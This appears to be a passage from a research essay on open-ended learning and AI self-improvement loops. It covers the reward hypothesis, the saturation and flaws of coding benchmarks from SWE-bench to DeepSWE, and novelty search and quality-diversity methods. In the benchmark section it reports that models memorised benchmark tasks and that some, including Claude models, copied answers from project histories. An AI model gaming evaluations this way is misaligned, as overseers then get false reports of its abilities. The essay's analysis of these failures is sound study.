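Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, A for the chosen action, and I for the information that θ and A carry about each other. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows, on average, in proportion to time.

A row of ten slot machines is not open-ended, however large the payouts, because the agent never needs more than the roughly 3.3 bits of information that identify one machine in ten. Zhu and Van Roy contrast this with a problem that resembles an endless row of switches. Each switch has an unknown value, which is negative on average, and the agent may turn on any finite number of them. To earn more, it has to find more switches with positive values, and there are always more to find. The agent will keep improving if it considers more switches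 over time at a suitable pace, but will stop if it only ever considers the first hundred.

The agent's objective in this example is always to maximize the total value of the switches it turns on, while the amount it has to learn keeps growing. A fixed objective is therefore compatible with open-ended learning, at least in this simple setting where actions have no lasting effects. But someone still has to supply the schedule by which the agent widens its view.

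### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI needs open-endedness to reach superhuman intelligence. They define such intelligence as the ability to do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. Humans gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so a system that surpasses them this broadly must be capable of it too.

The weak point in this argument is its dependence on the observer. A system that outperformed humans at everything would be superhuman, but if no human could learn from its results, it would fail the learnability condition for human observers. Hughes and colleagues recognize this possibility when they discuss safety. Open-endedness relative to human observers therefore seems necessary for AI to be useful and controllable, but not for it to be superhuman.

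They also argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended, for the same reason that the television showing uniform noise cannot. If the model could learn the patterns in its data, an observer could eventually learn them too, and would then stop being surprised. The model may still seem endlessly inventive to people, because its data cover more than anyone can remember.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in this reasoning. Developers retrain models on new data, and a model's output depends on its context, which can lead it to combine ideas in new ways. They are therefore more cautious about future models. They accept that a fixed dataset could in principle teach a model to make open-ended discoveries, but doubt that anyone could collect one efficiently, because people seldom record in full how ideas develop. They expected progress from scaling on fixed datasets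 alone to level off soon.

AI systems have made many discoveries since then. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch and a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. So systems built on foundation models can produce new knowledge. But this doesn't settle the argument about fixed datasets, because current models learn from much more than fixed text. The paper reports that later stages of training, often on artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training, or more.

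They agree that scaling up initial training will not be enough for superintelligence. They also find some inconclusive theoretical support for the view that extensions of current methods could get there without meeting a fundamental barrier. One barrier they consider is that models may only recombine human concepts. They suggest that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

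### Is reward enough?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that a single fixed objective could produce general intelligence. Reward is a number that measures how well an agent is doing. They hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. They argue that in a sufficiently complex world, almost any reward would lead a good enough agent to acquire many abilities while maximising it. This is a stronger claim than that a designer could devise a suitable reward for each ability.

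"Reward is Enough" gives the example of an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect many, it would have to recognize pebbles, find its way to beaches and understand the tides. It might also have to persuade people to help, invent new machines or build a company. Such an agent needs no separate bonus for novelty, because learning new things helps it collect more pebbles.

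The theory of ideal agents supports this point. AIXI, which Genewein and colleagues use as an upper limit on intelligence, maximizes expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. It explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its later reward, and stops once it is certain enough. But no computer can run AIXI, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a real agent would need. The steps towards a distant achievement often earn no reward by themselves, so a reward that is enough for an ideal agent may give a real one too little guidance.

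*Reward is enough* uses AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, as its main practical example. AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and in pursuing this one reward it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. Hughes and colleagues use AlphaGo as their first example of an open-ended system. These descriptions can both be right because the programs played against themselves, so their opponent kept improving while the objective stayed the same. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system can be open-ended and still have a fixed objective.

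Evolution also fits both accounts. Clune treats it as an open-ended process, while Silver and colleagues describe it as maximizing reproductive success. That criterion stays the same, but each species' environment includes other evolving species, so the traits that help an organism reproduce keep changing.

### Replies to the reward hypothesis

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that its supporters repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. The criticism is partly fair, because if an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always say that its world was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. Lecture slides from McGill University call the paper a "thought experiment", which is probably the fairest way to read it.

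In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that intelligence maximizes reward but deny that a single-number reward is enough. One problem is that a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a robot can score 10 for speed and 0 for safety, 0 for speed and 10 for safety, or 4 for both. With a weight of w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the extreme options earn 10w and 10(1 − w), while the compromise always earns 4. At least one extreme always earns 5 or more, so no weights select the compromise, even if the owner would prefer it.

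Another formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would select the compromise, so the example counts against weighted sums but not all single-number rewards. But Vamplew and colleagues point out that some preferences, such as putting safety strictly before speed, cannot be reduced to one number. They also argue that evolution has one objective but produced animals with many. For example, an animal must respond to pain immediately but can put off eating when it is hungry.

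In their alternative, an agent tracks several rewards separately, so it can adapt quickly when its priorities change. An agent that sees only the total has little basis for doing so. But if the objectives are fixed, having several doesn't make the agent any more open-ended than having one.

A related question is whether rewards can express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that rewards that depend only on the current state of the environment cannot express some tasks. Novelty could cause the same difficulty, since whether something is new depends on what came before. These limits do not refute Silver and colleagues, whose framework lets the reward depend on the whole history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to represent it, and treats this as separate from whether maximizing reward leads to intelligence.

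A more serious difficulty is that the phrase "rich environment" assumes a lot. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) points out that open-endedness requires more than complexity. Chess is complex, but its rules determine in advance everything that can happen. The pebble collector, by contrast, lives among people who can invent new tools, found rival companies or change the law. Silver and colleagues keep the reward fixed but rely on a world that never stops producing new problems.

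### Where the two camps disagree

Both camps think a fixed dataset is not enough. Silver and colleagues note that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The camps disagree about where new problems should come from. Silver and colleagues think a rich enough world supplies them and the agent needs only a reward. The open-endedness camp wants the learning system itself to seek or create them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that a continuing stream of new, learnable challenges could overcome the limits of static datasets and fixed environments. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) goes further and asks whether a system can revise its basic concepts and criteria for success.

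The case for a growing supply of problems is much stronger than the case for abandoning a fixed objective. In both AlphaGo and the endless row of switches, learning continues while the objective stays fixed, and the argument from superhuman intelligence does not rule this out.

Both camps' arguments give little reason to expect much from a self-improvement loop that keeps using the same small benchmark, which provides a fixed reward but not a rich world. Adding tasks would help only if something could also judge the results. Genewein and colleagues consider this need for judgment one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, because feedback would have to expand as quickly as the abilities it measures.

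## Can people keep the loop going by supplying new benchmarks?

The simplest way to keep a self-improvement loop going is for people to write a harder benchmark whenever the old one stops being useful. The search then continues with the new score, and the agents need no new components. AI developers already replace benchmarks this way when they measure their own models, and the recent history of coding benchmarks gives a good idea of how well it works.

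### From SWE-bench to DeepSWE

| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Best scores | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2023 | 2,294 | About 2 percent at release | OpenAI had engineers select a cleaner subset |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 33 percent at release, 80.9 percent by February 2026 | OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2025 | 1,865, of which 731 are public | From 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, on the public tasks | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in 2026 |
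| DeepSWE | May 2026 | 113 | 70 percent in June 2026, 79.0 percent in October | Still in use |

Common faults in SWE-bench are tests that reject correct fixes and task descriptions that are too vague. OpenAI tried to solve this by having three engineers check each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 as SWE-bench Verified (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

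Progress on the new set later slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out why, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. One task is to write a program that reads Python's type hints, but its tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Another task's description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also check for fixes to two others.

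The 59.4 percent applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark. An agent that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score at most 83.6 percent, so the leading score of 80.9 percent was already close to that limit.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, the model referred to a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not, and recalled which version of the software had introduced that parameter. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and exact fix for one task when given only the task's identifier. These examples show that the models had memorized some material, but not how much this raised each model's score.

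Contamination can distort a self-improvement loop even if the model's weights are frozen. A new prompt that helps the model recall a published fix would raise the score just as a better debugging tool would, and the search would have no way to distinguish the two changes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) presents longer tasks taken from private commercial code and from public projects with licences meant to discourage their use in training. OpenAI found much less contamination in this benchmark, but retracted its recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the public tasks are broken.

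A broken task can still be solvable. Human reviewers found that 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken mainly because weak tests let incomplete work pass. They found about another 25 percent broken mainly for other reasons, such as tests that require unstated details. An agent that failed every task in this second group could score at most about 75 percent, but the best agent scored 80.3 percent. It must have passed some of those tasks, either by guessing the missing details or by getting them from somewhere else.

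Some models have looked up benchmark answers instead of solving the problems themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because models were copying solutions from the projects' own version histories. VentureBeat reports that the data company Datacurve also caught Claude models reading the answers on existing benchmarks.

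Datacurve built DeepSWE to avoid these problems, using tasks written from scratch and solutions that were never submitted to the original projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 113 tasks from 91 projects, and each task has a handwritten test program that checks what the software does rather than how it is written. Datacurve says the reference solutions average 668 lines, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. Even so, the benchmark needed repairs within weeks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unreliable tests and fixed tasks that had broken because other software had changed.

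### Can the new benchmarks tell agents apart?

DeepSWE's best scores are now close together. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed six models from three companies scoring between 67.4 and 74.1 percent. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, which collects published results, lists a high of 79.0 percent in October for Muse Wonder Full, followed by 78.8 percent for Muse Wonder, both from Meta, and 77.9 percent for a version of Google's Gemini 4. The exact order means little because laboratories reported many of these scores themselves and used different scaffolds.

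Small gaps are hard to interpret because a benchmark is only a sample of possible tasks. Suppose two agents would solve 50 and 55 percent of all tasks of a certain kind. If each tries n tasks and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√[(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / n]

With 50 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two agents' scores is about 10 percentage points, twice the real difference of five points. The worse agent will tie with or beat the better one about a third of the time. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 3 points, and the worse agent will tie or win about 6 percent of the time. It takes roughly 800 tasks for a five-point difference to be twice its standard error.

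Testing both agents on the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise, because an easy task is easy for both. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference in their scores on 50 tasks falls from 10 points to 7. Repeated attempts reduce the luck in each result, but they cannot correct for unrepresentative tasks.

Bad tests make the problem worse. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, Datacurve reported false negatives of 25 percent and false positives of 8 percent. If these are the shares of correct solutions that fail and incorrect solutions that pass, an agent that truly solves a share p of the tasks will have an expected score of

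0.75p + 0.08(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.67p

A real difference of five points then appears as 3.35 points, and detecting it takes more than twice as many tasks. Datacurve has a commercial interest in a competing benchmark, so its figures deserve some caution, but OpenAI's audit found the same kinds of faults.

A self-improvement loop depends on detecting small differences, since a typical edit to a scaffold might change the score by only a few points. But benchmarks hard enough for current models tend to have few tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes 34 tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program git in another programming language, with up to 20 hours for each. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from companies' private code. If agents either passed or failed each task, the standard error in the example above would be 12 points with 34 tasks and 22 points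 with ten. FrontierSWE gives partial credit, which reduces the error somewhat.

Hard tasks are also expensive to use as an objective. A leaderboard shared in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, Hacker News, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 at $7.23 per task and Claude Fable 5 at $21.63, both at their highest settings. At those prices, testing 80 candidates once on every task would cost about $65,000 with GPT-5.5 or $196,000 with Claude Fable 5. The Darwin Gödel Machine's entire SWE-bench run cost only about $22,000, partly because it tested weak candidates on fewer tasks.

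Still, a well-chosen new benchmark can separate agents that score about the same on an old one. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.8 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) collected 100 tasks from working engineers, and on these Astra scored 63.7 percent and Gemini only 40.0. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3 percent, but its lead over Astra was not statistically significant.

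This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace a saturated benchmark. It also means that the choice of benchmark can decide which agent a search builds on. A loop that used DeepSWE would be equally likely to build on Astra or Gemini, while one that used ExpertCrowd-SWE would almost always build on Astra.

### How fast do people have to work?

Concern about short-lived benchmarks predates coding agents. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,765 benchmarks for vision and language and found that many quickly approached saturation, while many others never came into wide use. Akhtar and colleagues more recently found similar saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, though the two studies chose benchmarks and defined saturation differently.

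Some benchmarks now last only one generation of models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July 2026, scored 7.8 percent on the puzzle-game benchmark ARC-AGI-3. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent, with two scaffold settings changed. Astra also scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

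A simple calculation shows what this means for the people who write benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark takes b months to build and agents saturate it s months after its release. If k teams work in parallel and space out their releases evenly, a new benchmark appears every b/k months. At least one benchmark is always useful if

b/k ≤ s

If a benchmark takes 12 months to build and stays useful for eight, two teams are enough to keep the loop going. If it stays useful for only two months, six teams are needed. This assumes that every benchmark is good and that the teams stagger their releases.

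It also assumes that agents make no progress on a benchmark before its release, which is too generous. If authors decide at the start how hard the tasks should be, agents keep improving while the authors write them. Let L be the number of months from that decision to saturation. Only L − b months remain after release, so the condition becomes

b/k ≤ L − b

If L is eight months and building takes six, each benchmark is useful for two months, so keeping the loop going takes three teams. If L is six months, every benchmark is already saturated when it appears, and hiring more teams does not help. The teams then have to build benchmarks faster or design them for more capable agents.

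Benchmark designers can aim ahead of model progress by writing more tasks than they need and choosing among them at the last moment. Pigott selected the final 100 tasks for their difficulty to current frontier models, and on 80 of them no model earned full credit in all five attempts.

### Renewing tasks instead of replacing benchmarks

People can also renew a benchmark continuously. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a platform where people write questions that a current model gets wrong but other people can answer. These questions become training data or a new test, researchers train a better model, and people try to write questions that the new model gets wrong. The benchmark gets harder as the models improve, for as long as people can find mistakes.

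This method can distort what a benchmark covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that collecting only questions that a particular model gets wrong leaves out abilities the model already has. In a self-improvement loop, an edit could then break an old ability without lowering the agent's score, because the new tasks might no longer test it.

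Another approach is to collect new problems that people already create for other purposes. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from programming contests and records their dates, so that researchers can test a model only on problems published after its training data ends. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automates the collection of tasks from software projects. Its pipeline finds recent changes on GitHub, sets up each project, runs the tests and uses a model to estimate each task's quality. It produced more than 21,000 Python tasks.

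Fresh tasks can lower scores sharply, which leaves much more room for improvement. Because models might have seen the older security flaws in ExploitBench, OpenAI made a new version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0 percent on it, compared with 100 on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 percent, compared with 78.5. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

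Automation shortens the building time, b, but often lowers quality. SWE-bench Pro also took its tasks automatically from project histories, and OpenAI traces many of the benchmark's faults to this method. The developers who wrote the original tests were checking one particular change and had no reason to make the tests accept every valid alternative. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for evaluation.

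ExpertCrowd-SWE shows how much checking this involves. Before release, each task's reference solution must receive full marks, while the unchanged code and a change that does nothing must receive zero. For nearly half the tasks, the grading program also had to correctly classify alternative, lazy and deliberately deceptive solutions written to test it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish such evidence, including checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tests, and a second score on a cleaned subset.

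AI can do part of this work too. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, a filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and agents investigated them by running tests and examining earlier attempts. A researcher then made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 marked 249. The process using agents was more cautious than the engineers' review, but it made faults much easier to find. A further step would be to let the learner write its own tasks, which raises the separate problem of whether those tasks are worth solving.

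### The trade in training environments

Laboratories now buy tasks as well as collect them. A training environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of an online shop or a folder of code, with tasks and a program that scores the result. It has the same parts as a benchmark, but a laboratory uses the scores to train a model's weights. In September 2025, TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

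Specialist suppliers also make benchmarks. For *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) worked with 14 data companies to produce 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and recursive self-improvement. Specific Labs licensed the private code for Real-SWE from the companies that own it. These arrangements increase k, the number of teams at work, and provide material that models are unlikely to have seen.

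But the same tasks cannot be used for both training and testing for long. Once a laboratory has trained a model on an environment, the model's score there is little evidence of how well it will do on new tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE therefore keeps 76 of its 100 tasks secret. If buyers mainly pay for training material, there may also be too few good tasks left for testing, since the best ones are valuable for both.

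### Are people and agents already an open-ended system?

One could argue that people and agents together already form an open-ended system, so nothing more is needed. Agents solve a benchmark, people study what the agents still do badly, and people build the next benchmark to test that. Each benchmark from SWE-bench to DeepSWE corrected faults that people had found in earlier ones. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, the system would be open-ended for human observers if its products kept surprising them and teaching them something.

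People have been part of such loops since at least the early 1980s, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues note that the program's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

People have not run out of harder targets either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Other new benchmarks test different skills. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), for example, tests whether agents can keep building on code they wrote earlier, where a careless shortcut may cause problems much later.

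The main objection is that such a system can improve only as quickly as people supply targets. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) analyses how growth depends on the time each cycle of a feedback loop takes. Progress can approach infinite speed at a finite date only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which it could not do if the loop had to wait weeks for people to write each new benchmark. The loop could still improve very quickly, since the analysis also allows faster-than-exponential growth that never reaches infinite speed. The delay may even be an advantage for anyone worried about losing control of self-improving AI.

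Human imagination may also limit the loop, though this is less certain. All four benchmarks in the table give an agent existing code and run hidden tests on its changes. The later ones have longer tasks and better tests, but they don't measure a fundamentally different kind of achievement. GDPx and Real-SWE suggest that people test a wider range of skills when they have a reason to, usually a commercial one. Skills that nobody thinks to test, or that nobody would pay for, could be neglected for a long time.

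Replacing the benchmark also does little to preserve stepping stones. Suppose an edit makes an agent write a detailed plan before it changes any code. The plan may waste time and lower the score on short SWE-bench tasks, but it could be essential on a 668-line DeepSWE task. A search that keeps only its best agent would have discarded the edit before anyone introduced DeepSWE.

An archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's reduces this loss, because it would keep the planning agent and could test it again on the new benchmark. But until then, the old score would have determined which agents the search developed most, so the archive might contain one crude planner and dozens of refined tools for small repairs. Hyperagents' transfer to maths grading suggests that earlier work can give a search a head start on a new target, although the transfer did not significantly improve the final result. People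 would have to guess which abilities a later benchmark will need, and the most useful ones may not raise the score on any benchmark they have thought of so far.

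## Can a search make progress without an objective?

A search guided by a score tends to neglect candidates that don't raise it, even when they could lead to better ones later, so some researchers have removed the score from the search. Their best-known method, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Most of the evidence for it comes from small simulated robots and predates today's language-model agents.

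### Deception

An objective is deceptive if following it leads a search away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull their fingers out. To escape, they must first push their fingers further in. A search that scored each move by how close it brought the fingers to freedom would reject that push.

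The same thing can happen when a simulated robot learns to walk. If the score is the distance travelled, the highest-scoring early candidates are those that fall forward the furthest. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically but falls over at once scores lower, even though walking requires that rhythm. The search then refines the falls and discards the rhythmic swing that could have led to walking.

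One common remedy is to keep a more varied set of candidates, and another is to write a series of easier objectives that lead up to the hard one. Lehman and Stanley object that the score still guides the more varied search and that a series of objectives works only if its designer already knows the intermediate steps.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search replaces the score with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is. It repeats four steps:

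1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where a robot stops.
2. Compute the candidate's novelty, which is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and the archive.
3. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
4. Let the most novel candidates reproduce, with random changes.

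If x is the candidate and μ₁ to μ_k are its nearest neighbours, its novelty is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k

If k is 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3 has a novelty of 2, the average of those distances, while one whose neighbours are at 40, 50 and 60 has a novelty of 50. A behaviour becomes less novel as more candidates behave similarly, so the search has to keep moving. The archive here mainly records where the search has been, which discourages it from going back.

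Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a robot that had to find its way through a maze within a time limit. They compared three versions of the search, which differed only in the reward. Each used the same algorithm to evolve the neural network that controlled the robot, starting from small networks and gradually adding connections. The objective-based search rewarded robots for stopping a short straight-line distance from the goal, novelty search rewarded them for stopping where few others had, and the third version rewarded them at random. The mazes had dead ends close to the goal, which made straight-line distance deceptive.

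| Maze | Novelty search | Objective-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the objective-based search about 56,000. On the hard maze, the objective-based search did no better than selecting robots at random. Once many robots had stopped in a dead end, ending there was no longer very novel, so novelty search moved on to robots that could get further around the walls.

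Independent experiments support this result. Surprise search rewards behaviour that departs from a prediction based on recent trends. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared it with novelty search on harder mazes. In the hardest maze, the objective-based search failed in all 100 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 48 and surprise search in 67.

Lehman and Stanley also tried novelty search on a two-legged walking robot. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the objective-based search. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres.

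These experiments show that a reasonable-looking objective can be worse than none, but not that every objective for the same task would fail. In the maze, a score based on the distance to the goal along the corridors would not be deceptive. But calculating that distance requires already knowing the route, and nobody knows the route to the solution of a hard research problem in advance.

### Choosing what counts as different

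Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two walls from the hard maze. A robot could then wander into the empty space outside and keep stopping in new places without learning anything about the maze. Similarly, a self-rewriting agent can reword the comments in its code forever without becoming a better programmer.

The success of novelty search depends on which behaviours it treats as different, and also on how many are possible. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, each description contained 400 numbers, but the search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly. With a four-by-four grid, which distinguishes only 16 stopping places, it took about three times as long but still solved the maze. It did much worse when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats robots equally far from the goal as identical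 even if they are on opposite sides of it. The search then succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs.

Progress depends on whether the description of behaviour separates the stepping stones from everything else. A person usually has to choose that description, using knowledge of the task. Lehman and Stanley recorded where the robot stopped because the task was to reach a particular place, so their description reflected the goal even though the search ignored it.

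Researchers have tried to automate parts of this choice. Lehman and Stanley mention a general-purpose distance between behaviours, based on how much information one behaviour gives about another. *BR-NS* (2021) replaces the archive and nearest-neighbour calculation with a learned embedding, a network's numerical representation of behaviour. In a deceptive maze, it eventually reached every region, though slightly more slowly than ordinary novelty search. The method automates the measurement of novelty more than the choice of what to observe.

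A neural network can also learn the description by compressing recordings of behaviour into a few numbers. But a network trained to reproduce the recordings will preserve whatever varies most in them, which might be the lighting in a video instead of the robot's gait. A person can help by choosing promising candidates as the search runs, as in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). Later researchers have similarly used language models to judge novelty.

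### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not reward improvements to a solution unless they also make its behaviour new. Quality diversity methods address this by looking for many different kinds of candidate and the best example of each.

A standard method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, illustrate with robot design. The user chooses a performance score, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid, with one cell for tall, heavy robots, another for tall, light ones, and so on. After placing some random designs in the grid, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

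1. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its robot.
2. Test the copy to find its speed, height and weight.
3. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Otherwise, discard it.

A slow, heavy robot therefore survives as long as no faster robot has a similar height and weight. Its descendants may move into other cells and replace the robots there. Mouret and Clune argue that this movement between cells can lead to better designs than a separate search for each cell, because a good tall robot may descend from a short one.

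MAP-Elites still has an objective, but candidates compete on it only with others that have similar features. People must also still choose those features, and covering a large grid takes a lot of computation. Three features with ten ranges each give 1,000 cells, and six give a million. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that the method needs many evaluations and try to reduce the number by using what good candidates in different cells have in common.

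### A threshold instead of a ranking

Another way to keep novelty search away from useless behaviour is to require every parent to pass a basic test, called a minimal criterion. In the maze without outer walls, the test could be whether the robot stays inside. Candidates that pass may either all reproduce or compete on novelty alone, so one that passes easily has no advantage over one that barely passes.

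An experiment with simulated houses in *Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) shows a trade-off between novelty and quality. Pure novelty search found about 181 novel houses, but the average quality score of its population was only 0.033. With a minimum quality of 0.1 or 0.2, the search found about 62 novel houses, and average quality rose over the generations.

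Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, propose that open-ended evolution requires a minimal criterion, which in nature is surviving long enough to reproduce. They also propose three other requirements: new organisms must create new ways to meet the criterion, organisms must choose how they interact with the world, and their possible complexity must have no built-in limit.

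Soros and Stanley built an artificial world called Chromaria to test such ideas. Its coloured creatures can reproduce only if they find a place whose colours match their own. Successful creatures stay there permanently, so their bodies provide new colours for others to match. When Soros and Stanley made the creatures invisible to one another, evolution stagnated. When the creatures were visible, their paths varied about 2.5 times as much in one version of the world and 3.4 times as much in another.

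That experiment tested whether evolution needs new opportunities, but didn't test whether it needs a criterion. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) varied how closely the colours had to match, and ran a version in which every creature could reproduce. Evolution stagnated both when the criterion was very strict and when there was none. Using a threshold therefore still requires someone to judge how strict it should be.

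Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, applied the idea to two populations that evolve together, one of mazes and one of agents that navigate them. Each population has its own criterion. A single run produced a wide range of mazes and successful routes without any description of behaviour or archive of novel candidates. Uber points out that the method has a drawback, because it does not try to optimize an agent's solution to any particular maze and accepts any agent that just manages to get through.

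### The argument against ambitious objectives

Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, extend the argument from algorithms to science, technology and careers. They argue that the stepping stones to a great achievement rarely resemble it, so measuring progress towards the achievement is misleading. For example, the first computers used vacuum tubes, but nobody invented vacuum tubes to build a computer. Someone trying to build a computer a century earlier would have had little reason to work on vacuum tubes. Stanley and Lehman therefore recommend collecting interesting stepping stones without deciding in advance where they should lead.

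The history of invention is good evidence that people cannot plan every step of a distant invention, but weaker evidence that they should do without objectives. Successful inventions are a biased sample, since aimless projects that led nowhere are seldom recorded. Many inventors of stepping stones also had objectives. The Wright brothers wanted to fly, and used engine technology that other people had developed for other purposes. This looks more like MAP-Elites, in which many searches with different aims exchange their results, than like a search with no aims.

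Lehman and Stanley limit their own claim. In passages quoted in FoAM's reading notes, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, they accept that objectives work well when they are modest or only one stepping stone away. In their 2011 paper, they warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better than objective-based search. They suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it. They also doubt that novelty search suits tasks such as sorting data into categories, where no walls or laws of physics rule out pointless behaviour.

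Direct optimization is usually also the better choice for fixing a well-understood bug, since tests are a fairly reliable measure of whether a change helped. Inventing a new way for agents to remember their work is more likely to be a deceptive problem.

New behaviors can also stop being interesting. Lehman and Stanley point out that their maze search could continue forever after reaching the goal, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. It is debatable whether such a search has escaped objectives, since it still maximizes a novelty score.

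### Do self-rewriting agents search for novelty?

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) chooses parents by their score and number of working children, not by how differently they behave, although Zhang and colleagues call the child-count term a "novelty bonus" in *Hyperagents*. Some of the DGM's variety comes from chance. In its Polyglot runs, it picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and bases the next improvement on it, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026).

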